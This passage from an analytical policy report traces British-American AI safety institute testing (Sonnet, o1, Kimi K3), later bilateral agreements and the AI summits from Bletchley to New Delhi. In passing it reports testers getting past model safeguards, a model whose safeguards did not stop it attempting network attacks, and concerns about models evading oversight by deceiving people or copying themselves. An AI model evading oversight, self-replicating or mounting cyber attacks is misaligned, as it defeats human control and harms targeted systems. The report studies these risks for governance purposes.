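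The cyber results for o1 show why two testers can be better than one. On the American challenges, o1 beat the best reference model by ten percentage points, but on the British apprentice-level tasks it trailed by ten. Anyone who had seen only one institute's figures would not have known that o1's performance was mixed.

Comparing the two exercises is harder. The reference models for o1 were the four models the institutes had run in the Sonnet exercise, so the best score among them should have stayed about the same. It rose from 36 to 46 per cent on the British apprentice-level tasks and fell from 57 to 49 per cent on the American machine-learning tasks. The institutes may have changed the tasks or the software through which a model uses tools. They did adapt that software for o1, because the version of o1 they received had trouble using tools and formatting its answers. A score evidently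 depends on the test set-up as well as the model, which gives the two governments a good reason to want a shared method.

NIST calls the findings preliminary because the testers had limited time and resources, and it warns that small differences may fall within the margin of error. A version of o1 that used tools better might have scored higher.

The tests were only loosely "joint". The institutes ran "separate but complementary tests", and MLex put "joint" in quotation marks in its headline, *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024). The technical report on o1, NIST (2024), has separate British sections for methods and results. The published scores came from different sets of tasks, so they could not show whether one institute would have reproduced the other's findings.

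Both developers learned the findings before release, but the public learned them four weeks after the upgraded Sonnet was released and thirteen days after o1 was. In its safety report on o1, OpenAI mentions the institutes' tests but acknowledges that it leaves out the results. Anthropic released the upgraded Sonnet knowing that testers could get past the safeguards they were given to test. The decision was entirely Anthropic's, and it may have been reasonable, since a company can protect against misuse in other ways than through safeguards inside a model.

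### New names and a technology deal

The British AI Safety Institute said its mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, according to a note it added to its account of the Sonnet test (AI Security Institute, 2024). By September 2025 the American institute, now under the Trump administration, had also dropped "safety" from its name and become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

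The partnership continued after both changes, at least formally. On 18 September 2025 the two governments signed a Technology Prosperity Deal covering AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology. Under one clause of the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding*, the two institutes are to work towards best practices in measuring AI models and setting standards for them, improve their understanding of the most advanced models, and exchange staff.

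These tasks resemble those of 2024, but their stated purpose has changed from AI safety to "secure AI innovation". The word "safety" appears only in the deal's part on nuclear energy. The clause on the institutes does not commit them to another joint test. The AI part also leaves out the earlier promise to seek similar partnerships with other countries, and commits the governments to promoting exports of American and British chips, data centres and models. This change matters for the spread of agreements, because a country can buy a model without adopting a way of testing it.

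The deal is not legally binding and commits neither government to spend money. It takes effect only alongside "substantive progress" on a wider trade agreement. Press reports in December 2025 said that the United States had suspended it out of frustration with the trade talks. A dispute over tariffs or food standards could therefore delay a plan for testing AI. The suspension probably did limited damage to the institutes, because the deal leaves existing agreements between the governments unchanged, including the 2024 memorandum.

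Meanwhile, both institutes kept working with developers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how each institute tested several versions of Constitutional Classifiers, a system that detects and blocks attempts to get past a model's safeguards, before the company released models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic says the findings helped it strengthen its defences. This is the best evidence that the institutes' tests led a developer to change something, although it comes from the developer itself. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes similar voluntary work with OpenAI.

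### Kimi K3 and the dispute over access in 2026

In July 2026 the institutes jointly evaluated the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot had released it on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. NIST published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July.

One test simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one attempt out of ten, so the institutes concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended networks by itself once someone had given it a way in. In another test of 41 known flaws in browser software, it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, which the leading models managed in 20 cases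 on average. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. NIST cautions that the institutes ran only a small selection of tests and that the simulated network had no active defenders.

The institutes cooperated more closely on this exercise than in 2024, because they published one set of results under both names. Kimi K3 was also publicly accessible, so the exercise matches the memorandum's wording better than the better-known tests of Sonnet and o1 do.

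Two months later the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to the British institute until the US government had tested them, according to a Politico report cited in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. A senior official said the administration wanted time to secure American systems first.

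The British institute's access to new models had become less reliable but had not ended. Anthropic had not given it Mythos 5.1, saying the model was available only to some American organisations. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described this as the second time in a month that the company had declined to submit a model. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that it still had early access to other leading models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

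The administration soon changed its mind. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that American developers could again share unreleased models with Britain, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, then said that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and working with the US government. But he added that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

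By then the American institute was struggling. It had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) describes an order from President Trump that fits the new name, requiring federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its annual budget was 10 million dollars, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

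Control over the centre was also moving to the White House. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that, about six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited two White House officials to help manage it, including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. If both reports are accurate, Cairncross's office asked companies to hold models back from the British institute, and he had also been invited to help run its American partner.

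The Kimi K3 assessment appears to be the last joint evaluation the two bodies have published. Narayan's statement suggests that they still cooperate, but because the American centre publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether they test models together or mostly exchange information. The British institute still publishes on its own. In December it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours to complete a simulated cyber attack that the institute had spent five months building, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* (2026).

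### What the memorandum caused

The memorandum between the institutes probably had little to do with their access to unreleased models. Anthropic gave the British institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, before the American one had any agreement with the company. Both institutes later tested Anthropic's safeguards under what Anthropic calls its "respective agreements" with them. Britain also has its own voluntary memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI, the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) and *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities*. The OpenAI memorandum provides for sharing technical information about models' capabilities and risks.

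Microsoft followed the same pattern in May 2026. IT Pro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reported that it agreed on different work with each institute. The developers do not credit the memorandum. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* presents the joint test of the upgraded Sonnet as part of the company's own effort to work with outside experts. This is weak evidence, because a company might well describe the test that way whatever the memorandum's role, but it is consistent with the other evidence.

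The memorandum more plausibly explains the cooperation between the institutes. They ran the same reference models in late 2024, published their results together and, by 2026, combined their findings. Separate agreements with companies would have given them no particular reason to do this. The memorandum's effect is still uncertain, because allied governments founded the institutes at the same time and had already discussed joint testing at Bletchley. Staff might have cooperated informally without a signed text.

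What would have happened without cooperation is easier to estimate for Kimi K3, because neither institute needed an American developer's permission to test it. The AI Security Institute had already said it intended to test the model once Moonshot published the weights. NIST reported that the American centre had evaluated an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, by itself. Each institute could therefore probably have produced its own assessment within weeks. By working together, they published one a few days before the planned release of the weights, and gave governments a single account of the model's abilities instead of two that might have disagreed.

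The memorandum did not protect the British institute's access to American models when the White House intervened in September 2026. It had never given Britain a right to those models, so the White House's request did not breach the memorandum. Narayan credited talks between the two governments with restoring access. Two years of joint work may have made those talks easier, but the British institute's technical reputation and the wider alliance are equally plausible explanations.

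## The two-country agreements that came after it

Britain and the United States promised in their 2024 memorandum to seek similar partnerships with other countries. The International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, wrote in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* that other countries had "adopted" the British-American model. Its two examples were Singapore, which signed a memorandum with Britain in November 2024, and Canada, which "followed suit" in June 2025.

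Both countries made their agreements with Britain, so neither example shows that the idea spread without help from one of the original signatories.

The ITU also got some of the details wrong. The UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024) announced cooperation between the British and Canadian institutes on 20 May 2024, seven weeks after the British-American memorandum and more than a year before the date the ITU gives. The ITU adds that Canada linked its institute and the Canadian AI company Cohere to "the same testing protocols", citing a post by Cohere. The prime ministers' text of June 2025, published by the UK government as *Joint statement between the Prime Minister of the United Kingdom* (2025), announces a coming partnership agreement between the two institutes and separate memoranda with Cohere, which are partly about data centres in Canada and the company's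 expansion in Britain. It contains no testing protocols.

The ITU also overlooked the best example available at the time, the agreement on AI safety that Singapore and the European Union made on 20 November 2024. Singapore had signed with Britain two weeks earlier, and the EU had no part in the British-American memorandum.

### Thirteen agreements in two and a half years

Between May 2024 and November 2026, governments announced at least thirteen two-country texts that covered the safety or testing of advanced AI, counting the European Union as one party.

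| Date | Parties | Form | Promised work on AI safety | Known results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May 2024 | Britain, Canada | Announced partnership | Testing expertise, secondments, shared computing power | None |
| 6 November 2024 | Britain, Singapore | Memorandum of cooperation | Research, standards, testing frameworks | None |
| 20 November 2024 | Singapore, European Union | Administrative arrangement | Joint tests, benchmarks, standards, research | None |
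| 15 June 2025 | Britain, Canada | Prime ministers' statement | Partnership agreement between the institutes | Canadian grant for British research |
| 18 September 2025 | Britain, United States | Technology deal | Best practice in measuring models, staff exchanges | Joint assessment of Kimi K3 (also within the 2024 memorandum) |
| 5 March 2026 | Australia, Canada | Memorandum of understanding | Information, evaluation tools, joint research, standards | None |
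| 25 May 2026 | Britain, Australia | Memorandum of understanding | Information, joint research, evaluation practice | None |
| 14 June 2026 | Britain, Japan | Technology partnership | Science of evaluation, through the international network | None |
| Mid-2026 | Britain, Germany | Joint statement | Evaluation practice, shared research priorities | None |
| 8 July 2026 | Canada, South Korea | Memorandum between institutes | Information, evaluation tools, standards | None |
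| 17 July 2026 | France, Germany | Joint statement | Closer cooperation on AI safety and development | None |
| 13 October 2026 | Britain, Canada | Renewed partnership | Security standards, sensitive reporting, coordinated evaluations | None |
| 12 November 2026 | Britain, Norway | Statement of intent | Testing practice, knowledge of capabilities and risks | None |

Other agreements resemble these only in form. The Government of Canada's *Canada and the European Union to deepen their collaboration on artificial intelligence* (2025) announces a memorandum that is mainly about getting businesses to use AI, but also covers standards, skills and basic research. According to CFJC Today's *Canada wraps up G7 tech ministers' meeting after signing EU, U.K. deals* (2025), Canada signed further memoranda with Germany and Britain at about the same time, on digital issues that included AI. A memorandum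 about adopting AI fails the first test of spread because its content is different.

### What the later texts kept from 2024

Nearly all the later agreements promise some exchange of information, but the limits vary. Britain and the United States planned to share information across all their institutes' work, as far as the law and their contracts allowed. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026) is more restrictive. It rules out sharing security-classified information and treats the rest as confidential. The two countries are close allies and have other ways to exchange secrets, but their institutes could not use this memorandum to discuss, for example, a classified test of whether a model can help design a weapon.

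The British-American plan for evaluation methods was ambitious, with common procedures and even common infrastructure. Most later partners promised less. Britain and Germany will share best practice and align their research priorities, according to the German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce's *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security*. The UK government's *UK-Japan Frontier Technology Partnership* covers eleven areas, including quantum computing and the dismantling of old nuclear plants, and has only one sentence on evaluation methods. Singapore went further and planned to develop testing frameworks jointly with Britain, according to its Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *New Singapore-UK Agreement to Strengthen Global AI Safety and Governance* (2024).

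Joint tests almost disappeared. Only one of the new partnerships clearly provides for them. Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Singapore and the European Union Agree to Strengthen Collaboration on AI Safety* (2024) lists joint assessments of general-purpose models among the areas of cooperation, but gives no number or date. Most governments that signed later left themselves nothing so easy to check as the British-American promise of at least one joint test. (Some published only a summary, as Britain and the United States did, so a signed text may contain more.)

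About half of the later partnerships also cover staff exchanges. Britain and Canada initially went further than the British-American memorandum, which promised only to explore exchanges. They said they would "put measures in place" for exchanges and secondments, and would also share computing power. Australia and Canada also plan to exchange staff. Britain's memorandum with Australia would "open the door" to exchanges, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. The published accounts of the agreements with Singapore, Japan, South Korea and Norway don't mention staff exchanges between institutes.

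Most of the texts mention standards, an area where some governments have also made agreements in larger groups. In June 2026 the national standards bodies of South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Australia and Canada signed a single memorandum on preparing AI standards (Hong, 2026, *South Korea Partners with 4 Nations, Including UK and Australia*). Linking the same five countries in pairs would have taken ten agreements. Standards may suit a larger group because a standard becomes more useful as more countries accept it, and because drafting one rarely requires anyone to reveal a secret.

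### The renewed agreement between Britain and Canada

Britain and Canada announced their partnership on AI safety in 2024, and again in 2025 and 2026. The Cabinet Office text of October 2026 contains three things that the 2024 announcement did not.

In 2024 the two governments planned to exchange information about standards for the safety of advanced AI. They now intend to develop "interoperable" security standards, so that each country can recognise security practices that meet the other's standard. A developer might then have to prove only once that it protects its models properly. The two governments have not yet named a standard and still have to decide which ones to pursue.

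They will also use Five Eyes channels for "sensitive reporting". Five Eyes is the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Its members' cyber security agencies already share information about threats. In June 2026 their joint statement, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement on the AI shift*, urged company leaders to prepare for attacks that use AI. The channels are the most important addition, because they deal with the problem that Australia and Canada had avoided seven months earlier. If the British institute found that a new model could break into a power company's systems, it would have a secure way to warn Canada. But the institute would still have to follow any conditions the developer had set on who sees the results.

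The third addition is a promise to explore "coordinated evaluation activities", a term the two governments do not explain. It could mean that both institutes run the same tests on one model, or that they divide the tests between them to save time. Either way, a promise to explore evaluations is weaker than the British-American promise to carry one out.

The new text is also weaker than the old one in places. It does not mention shared computing power, and the two governments will now only explore staff exchanges, which they said in 2024 they would facilitate. This suggests that exchanges had not become routine in the meantime, though the drafters may just have been careful.

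The Five Eyes clause makes the agreement deeper but limits how far it can spread, because most other countries would find the clause hard to copy. Singapore, Japan, South Korea, Germany, France and Norway are outside the alliance, so they would need to arrange their own secure channels.

### Britain's place in the network

Britain is a party to nine of the thirteen texts, but that figure is somewhat misleading because three of the nine are with Canada and one renews cooperation with the United States. The White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) says the deal "strengthens and refocuses" the existing partnership between the two countries' institutes.

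Ten new pairs of governments have made agreements, counting each pair once and excluding Britain's pairing with the United States. Britain is in six of them, with Canada, Singapore, Australia, Japan, Germany and Norway. The other four are Singapore with the European Union, Australia with Canada, Canada with South Korea, and France with Germany. In each of these four, at least one government also has an agreement with Britain.

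Other agreements could change the count, such as the technology deals the United States has signed with Japan, South Korea and India. If all three contained clauses on AI testing, Britain would belong to six of thirteen new pairs, or less than half, instead of six of ten. It would still have more partners than any other country.

Canada is a smaller hub, with Britain, Australia and South Korea as partners, and its agreements give the clearest evidence of copying. In its memorandum with Australia, Canada agreed to exchange information on "AI technologies, risks, methodologies, tools and evaluations". Four months later, the same list appeared in the same order in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding* (2026). Both agreements then cover standards for evaluation, AI-generated content, the science of measurement and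 technical safeguards, so Canadian officials probably reused their own draft.

That draft does not seem to come from the British-American memorandum, whose summary mentions neither AI-generated content nor measurement science. Some of the draft's language is closer to Singapore's account of its arrangement with the European Union, since both refer to "technological innovation" and to "economic and technological advancement". These may be stock phrases that diplomats use in any technology agreement.

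### Imitation, diplomacy or a shared response

All thirteen texts came after April 2024, so they pass the second test of spread. But governments were already making agreements like these on AI. In June 2023, before any country had an AI safety institute, Britain and Singapore signed a memorandum promising to explore cooperation on AI. Britain and Canada agreed to cooperate on computing power for AI in the UK government's *UK-Canada cooperation in AI compute* (2024), two months before the British-American memorandum. The British-American memorandum may have shown how two institutes could work together, but Canada and Singapore already knew they could sign a memorandum with Britain.

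The third test is whether a later agreement has a link to the original. The agreements with Britain have an obvious one, because Britain had promised to look for more partners. In April 2026 its technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that Britain would work with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). Over the next seven months Britain announced agreements with Australia, Japan, Germany, Canada and Norway. These agreements look much more like the result of one government's diplomacy than of five governments separately deciding to imitate a memorandum.

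The summits may instead explain the later agreements. On 21 May 2024, ten countries and the European Union affirmed the importance of international cooperation on AI safety in the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). Every party to the ten new pairs except Norway was among them. Most of the later agreements are therefore between governments that had already jointly promised to cooperate.

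The governments' explanations fit this account. Singapore said its agreement with Britain was in line with the two countries' promises at Bletchley. Japan and Britain planned for their institutes to work through the international network of institutes. In *Australia and Canada agree to strengthen cooperation on AI safety*, the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources traced the two countries' memorandum to joint work on AI-generated content in the same network. The governments did not mention the British-American memorandum when they announced these agreements. Ministers seldom credit other countries' agreements, so the omission proves little, but it leaves the ITU's claim without direct support.

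More capable models also seem to have played a part. Governments produced six of the thirteen texts in the two years before April 2026 and the other seven in the following seven months. That April, the British institute published its evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which found that the model could exploit security weaknesses. Kendall said the evaluation had led other countries to seek out the institute. Her explanation is plausible, although a minister has reason to promote her own institute. When Britain signed with Australia a month later, it cited the rapid progress of AI in cyber attacks as a reason for the agreement.

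If Kendall was right, this was partly learning in the political scientists' sense, but other governments were learning more from the British institute's tests and evident skill than from any agreement it had signed. They wanted access to its expertise, and a memorandum was the usual way to get it.

The evidence that other governments directly copied the British-American memorandum is weak. The Seoul statement largely explains which governments signed agreements, and stronger models help to explain why so many signed in 2026. British diplomacy accounts for most of the two-country agreements. Canada's agreements with Australia and South Korea are the best evidence that the practice has begun to spread without Britain, although Canada learned it partly by working with Britain.

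### Countries without agreements

China is not a party to any of the thirteen texts, and the United States is a party to only one, with Britain. Canada signed with its European partners in December 2025 at a meeting that American representatives also attended, but it announced no such deal with the United States. Most of the agreements are therefore between governments that depend on American or Chinese developers for the models they most need to test.

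No African or Latin American government appears either, nor does India, although it hosted the 2026 summit. This is a predictable weakness of cooperation in pairs, because an institute with a small staff will choose partners that already have expertise to share, and a country with no institute has little to offer in return. An agreement can sometimes come before the expertise, however. Australia was still setting up its institute when it signed with Britain, and it expected the agreement to help it build technical skill, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026).

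European Union law also limits what member states can agree to. When Germany issued its statement with Britain, its digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said the cooperation reflected the powers that EU law gives the EU AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models under the AI Act. Germany can exchange testing methods with any country, but it could hardly agree with Britain on separate rules for developers. MLex's *Franco-German AI security and development partnership announced* (2026) likewise describes that partnership as a complement to existing EU and United Nations frameworks.

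### A common form with few obligations

No binding principle has spread through these agreements, because none of them appears to contain one. Australia and Canada state that their memorandum creates no legal rights or obligations and requires no new spending, and that they will settle disputes by talking. Britain's texts with Japan and Norway are also expressly non-binding. Under the text with Norway, cooperation depends on available resources, and AI security is one of six areas, which also include defence and computing infrastructure. None of the published terms sets a level of danger at which a company must stop, or requires a developer to submit a model for testing. Myuhng-Joo Kim, who heads the South Korean institute, described the institute "not as a regulator but as a sherpa" when it signed with Canada.

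Agreements between institutes and companies may matter more for access to models, and these have spread too. In June 2026 the South Korean institute signed a memorandum with OpenAI to work on a framework for evaluating AI security, including assessments suited to the Korean language and society. OpenAI already had agreements with institutes in the United States, Britain and Japan, according to The Korea Times (2026). As with Britain's agreements with other countries, these four have a party in common, so they do not show that the governments copied one another.

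The fourth test is whether governments acted on what they signed, and most of the agreements have led to little visible action. Six weeks after the British and Canadian prime ministers met in June 2025, the Government of Canada (2025) announced that the Canadian institute would give 1 million dollars to the British institute's work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Sending money to another country goes beyond what governments promised in most of the agreements, but the grant paid for research rather than a joint test. Apart from Britain and the United States, no two countries are known to have published a joint evaluation of a model under their own agreement, though several of the institutes have tested models together through their international network.

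It is too early to expect much from agreements signed in the second half of 2026. The memorandum between Australia and Canada is easier to assess because it has deadlines. The two governments had 30 days to name the officials in charge and 180 days to write a workplan. If the memorandum took effect on the day Australia published it, the workplan was due at the beginning of September 2026, but the memorandum does not require either government to publish the plan.

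## The summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Most of the governments that made two-country agreements on AI safety had already met at a series of summits. Four took place between November 2023 and February 2026, and governments endorsed a joint text after each one. The number of endorsing countries roughly tripled over that period. The wording on severe risk became more precise at the second summit and had disappeared by the third.

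### Bletchley Park, November 2023

The UK government's text of the Bletchley Declaration lists the European Union and the 28 countries represented at the summit, including the United States, China and Britain, and records no refusals. These governments saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", intentional or not, from the most capable models. No later declaration in the series contains a stronger warning.

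Their promises were much milder than the warning. They promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies at home, which could differ from country to country. They also promised to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety to complement "multilateral, plurilateral and bilateral collaboration". So the founders of the largest forum expected bilateral agreements to exist alongside it.

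On the first day at Bletchley, the UK government (2023) announced that the next hosts had been confirmed. Britain also launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the companies that joined the second day's discussion of testing.

The companies were slow to act on that discussion. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) cited a Politico report that four large developers had agreed at Bletchley to allow testing of their models before release, but that three of them had not given the British institute this access by late April 2024. Anthropic gave the institute an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet only after that report.

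### Seoul, May 2024

Governments agreed on two main texts in Seoul. Leaders of ten countries and the European Union, the same group that had discussed testing at Bletchley, adopted the Seoul Declaration, which has an annex on cooperation in safety science. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union adopted a longer statement. Both texts are in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

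Brazil, China and Ireland endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but are not listed in the ministers' statement, while Mexico and New Zealand are new to the list. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024) notes that Chinese officials attended in person and joined the discussions on safety, but gives no reason for China's absence from the list.

The ministers described the dangers more specifically than the governments at Bletchley had. They recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it could meaningfully help people outside governments make or use chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They also accepted a role in promoting "credible external evaluations" of dangerous models developed in their own countries.

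They then planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe unless someone reduced them, and they hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. This was the closest the summits came to a common danger threshold, the kind of duty for which the case for having few members is strongest.

Seoul also produced the plan for a network of national institutes and the companies' Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

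### Paris, February 2025

The statement governments endorsed in Paris contains no proposals for thresholds. In the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), the signatories commend the first two summits for advancing cooperation on safety and "note" the voluntary commitments made there. The only specific risk they pledge to keep addressing is the risk to "information integrity", roughly the reliability of what people read and see.

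Most of the statement deals with access to AI, innovation, jobs, energy use and the needs of developing countries. Its practical results were a platform and incubator for AI projects in the public interest, an observatory on AI's energy use and a network of observatories on employment. *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the American think tank CSIS, reports that France also announced more than 109 billion euros of investment, and describes attracting investment as one of the host's goals.

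Published counts of the signatories differ. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* gives 60 countries, and CSIS counts 61 countries and regional blocs. The Canadian copy of the declaration lists 58 countries, plus the European Union and the African Union Commission, so 60 is correct only if it includes those two organisations. China and India signed.

The United States and Britain did not sign, "apparently for contrary reasons", as the Law Gazette put it. The United States gave no formal explanation, but in a speech at the summit Vice President JD Vance argued that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and that policies for growth should come before safety. According to the German broadcaster DW, he also warned that buying cheap technology could mean "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master".

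Britain complained that the statement did too little. A government spokesperson told the BBC that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. Downing Street denied that it was following the Americans. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, struggled to find anything in the text that Britain could disagree with. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, welcomed the refusal partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners.

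### New Delhi, February 2026

The United States, Britain, China, Russia and Iran all endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 89 endorsers, made up of 87 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (a United Nations agency).

Other published totals differ mainly because governments kept joining. India's technology ministry counted 88 countries and organisations on 21 February, then added Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The embassy's list includes Bangladesh but not the other two, and adding those gives 89 countries and two organisations, which matches the ministry's total of 91. Nigeria and Türkiye are the only countries from the original Bletchley list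 missing from the New Delhi list.

The declaration has seven themes, including access to AI resources, skills, science, energy efficiency and economic growth. Its signatories mostly "take note of" or "recognize" voluntary projects, and the word "voluntary" appears ten times. One project is the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice, which could help a new institute learn how to test models. Another is a charter on wider access to the basic resources for AI. The summit also produced two voluntary New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, the first of which concerns data on how people use AI, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026).

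Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) called the week "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments". Some participants had hoped middle powers would find a way to stop the benefits of AI from going mostly to a few American and Chinese companies, and they left with mixed feelings.

Britain's endorsement of the New Delhi text casts doubt on the reason it gave for rejecting the Paris statement a year earlier. The New Delhi text does not discuss national security and covers global governance even less than the Paris statement did. A wish to stay close to Washington would explain both decisions, although British ministers may have come to expect less from these texts.

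The wording helps explain the American change of position. In Paris, governments had called for less market concentration, greater equality and new United Nations bodies on AI. The New Delhi text includes none of these calls and refers instead to national sovereignty and "industry-led voluntary measures".

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* lists prosperity for all and "trustworthy, responsible and safe use" as the two priorities, so safety is due to return to the agenda, at least in name. NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026) reported that Switzerland also wants to establish stable processes for international dialogue. That would address a weakness of the series, in which each host has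 largely chosen its own subject. The United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit, according to Swissinfo.

### From catastrophic harm to "security aspects"

The table compares the text that most governments endorsed at each summit. The European Union endorsed all four.

| Summit | Countries | United States | Britain | China | Wording on severe risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 28 (New Zealand joined later) | Yes | Yes | Yes | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
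| Seoul, 2024 | 27 | Yes | Yes | No | "severe risks" from help with weapons and from evading human oversight |
| Paris, 2025 | 58 | No | No | Yes | None |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 89 | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |

Governments addressed development from the first summit, at Bletchley, where they wrote about the digital divide and helping developing countries build their own AI capacity. In Seoul, they made safety one of three related goals, alongside innovation and inclusivity. By Paris, safety had shrunk to a short passage near the end of the summit statement.

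The words "risk" and "safety" do not appear in the New Delhi Declaration, but one sentence seems to be loosely based on the Bletchley Declaration. In 2023, governments affirmed that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" was "especially urgent". In 2026, they noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". If the drafters worked from the older text, they kept its sentence structure but replaced "risks" with "security aspects" and "especially urgent" with "important". They would then have borrowed the wording without the content that the first test of spread requires.

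Eighteen countries, including France, India, Japan, Kenya and Singapore, endorsed the most widely supported text at each of the four summits. The United States, Britain and China each endorsed some of these texts but not all four. Only the first and last texts had the support of all three, and the last has no wording on severe risk.

### A lost purpose or a wider membership

Critics can argue that the series lost its purpose. Governments first met because they feared catastrophic harm from frontier models, and 27 months later they adopted a text that did not mention it. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *AI Action Summit*, reported from Paris that discussions of AI risks were sidelined. The ministers' unfinished work on thresholds is probably the best evidence for this view, because it was a specific task with a set date and the Paris text does not mention it.

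The more favourable reading is that the summits gave up focus to gain members. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) described New Delhi as a decisive shift from "theoretical hazards" to spreading AI's benefits, and noted that organisers billed it as the first summit of the series in the Global South. Three African countries endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, and twelve endorsed the New Delhi declaration. A government whose citizens can barely get access to AI may think a summit about models built in California addresses other countries' problems. The United States and China also endorsed the same text for the first time since 2023, which has some value given how little else they agreed on.

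But wider membership probably did not require the loss of focus. India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all supported the ministers' statement in Seoul, which contains the most detailed wording on severe risk in the series. The two governments that refused to sign in Paris were founders of the process. The hosts' priorities and the change of administration in Washington explain the new wording better than the number of countries does. France wanted investment, India wanted wider access to AI, and the Trump administration objected to what it regarded as excessive caution.

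New participants also gained less from the wider membership than the argument from fairness calls for. Governments in New Delhi gained a say on skills, energy and access, which all matter, but the declaration gave them no say in how companies or the leading AI powers manage dangerous models. The hazards were also becoming less theoretical, as the joint British-American assessment of Kimi K3 showed five months later.

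### The International AI Safety Report

A report by scientists has stayed closer to the summits' original subject than the declarations have. It began at Bletchley as a "State of the Science" report led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of machine learning. According to a UK ministerial statement, its purpose was to collect the latest research so that governments could share an understanding of what frontier AI can do and how it might cause harm. An interim version appeared before the Seoul summit, and the first full edition appeared before the Paris summit.

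Independent researchers chaired by Bengio write the report, and more than 100 contributed to the second edition. More than 30 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations nominate members of an advisory panel. The panel comments on drafts, but the researchers decide what the report contains, and they make no policy recommendations. By contrast, governments approve the summaries of the United Nations climate panel's reports line by line. Because governments don't have to approve the AI report, it avoids the bargaining that weakens summit declarations, and a government can nominate an expert without accepting any of the report's conclusions.

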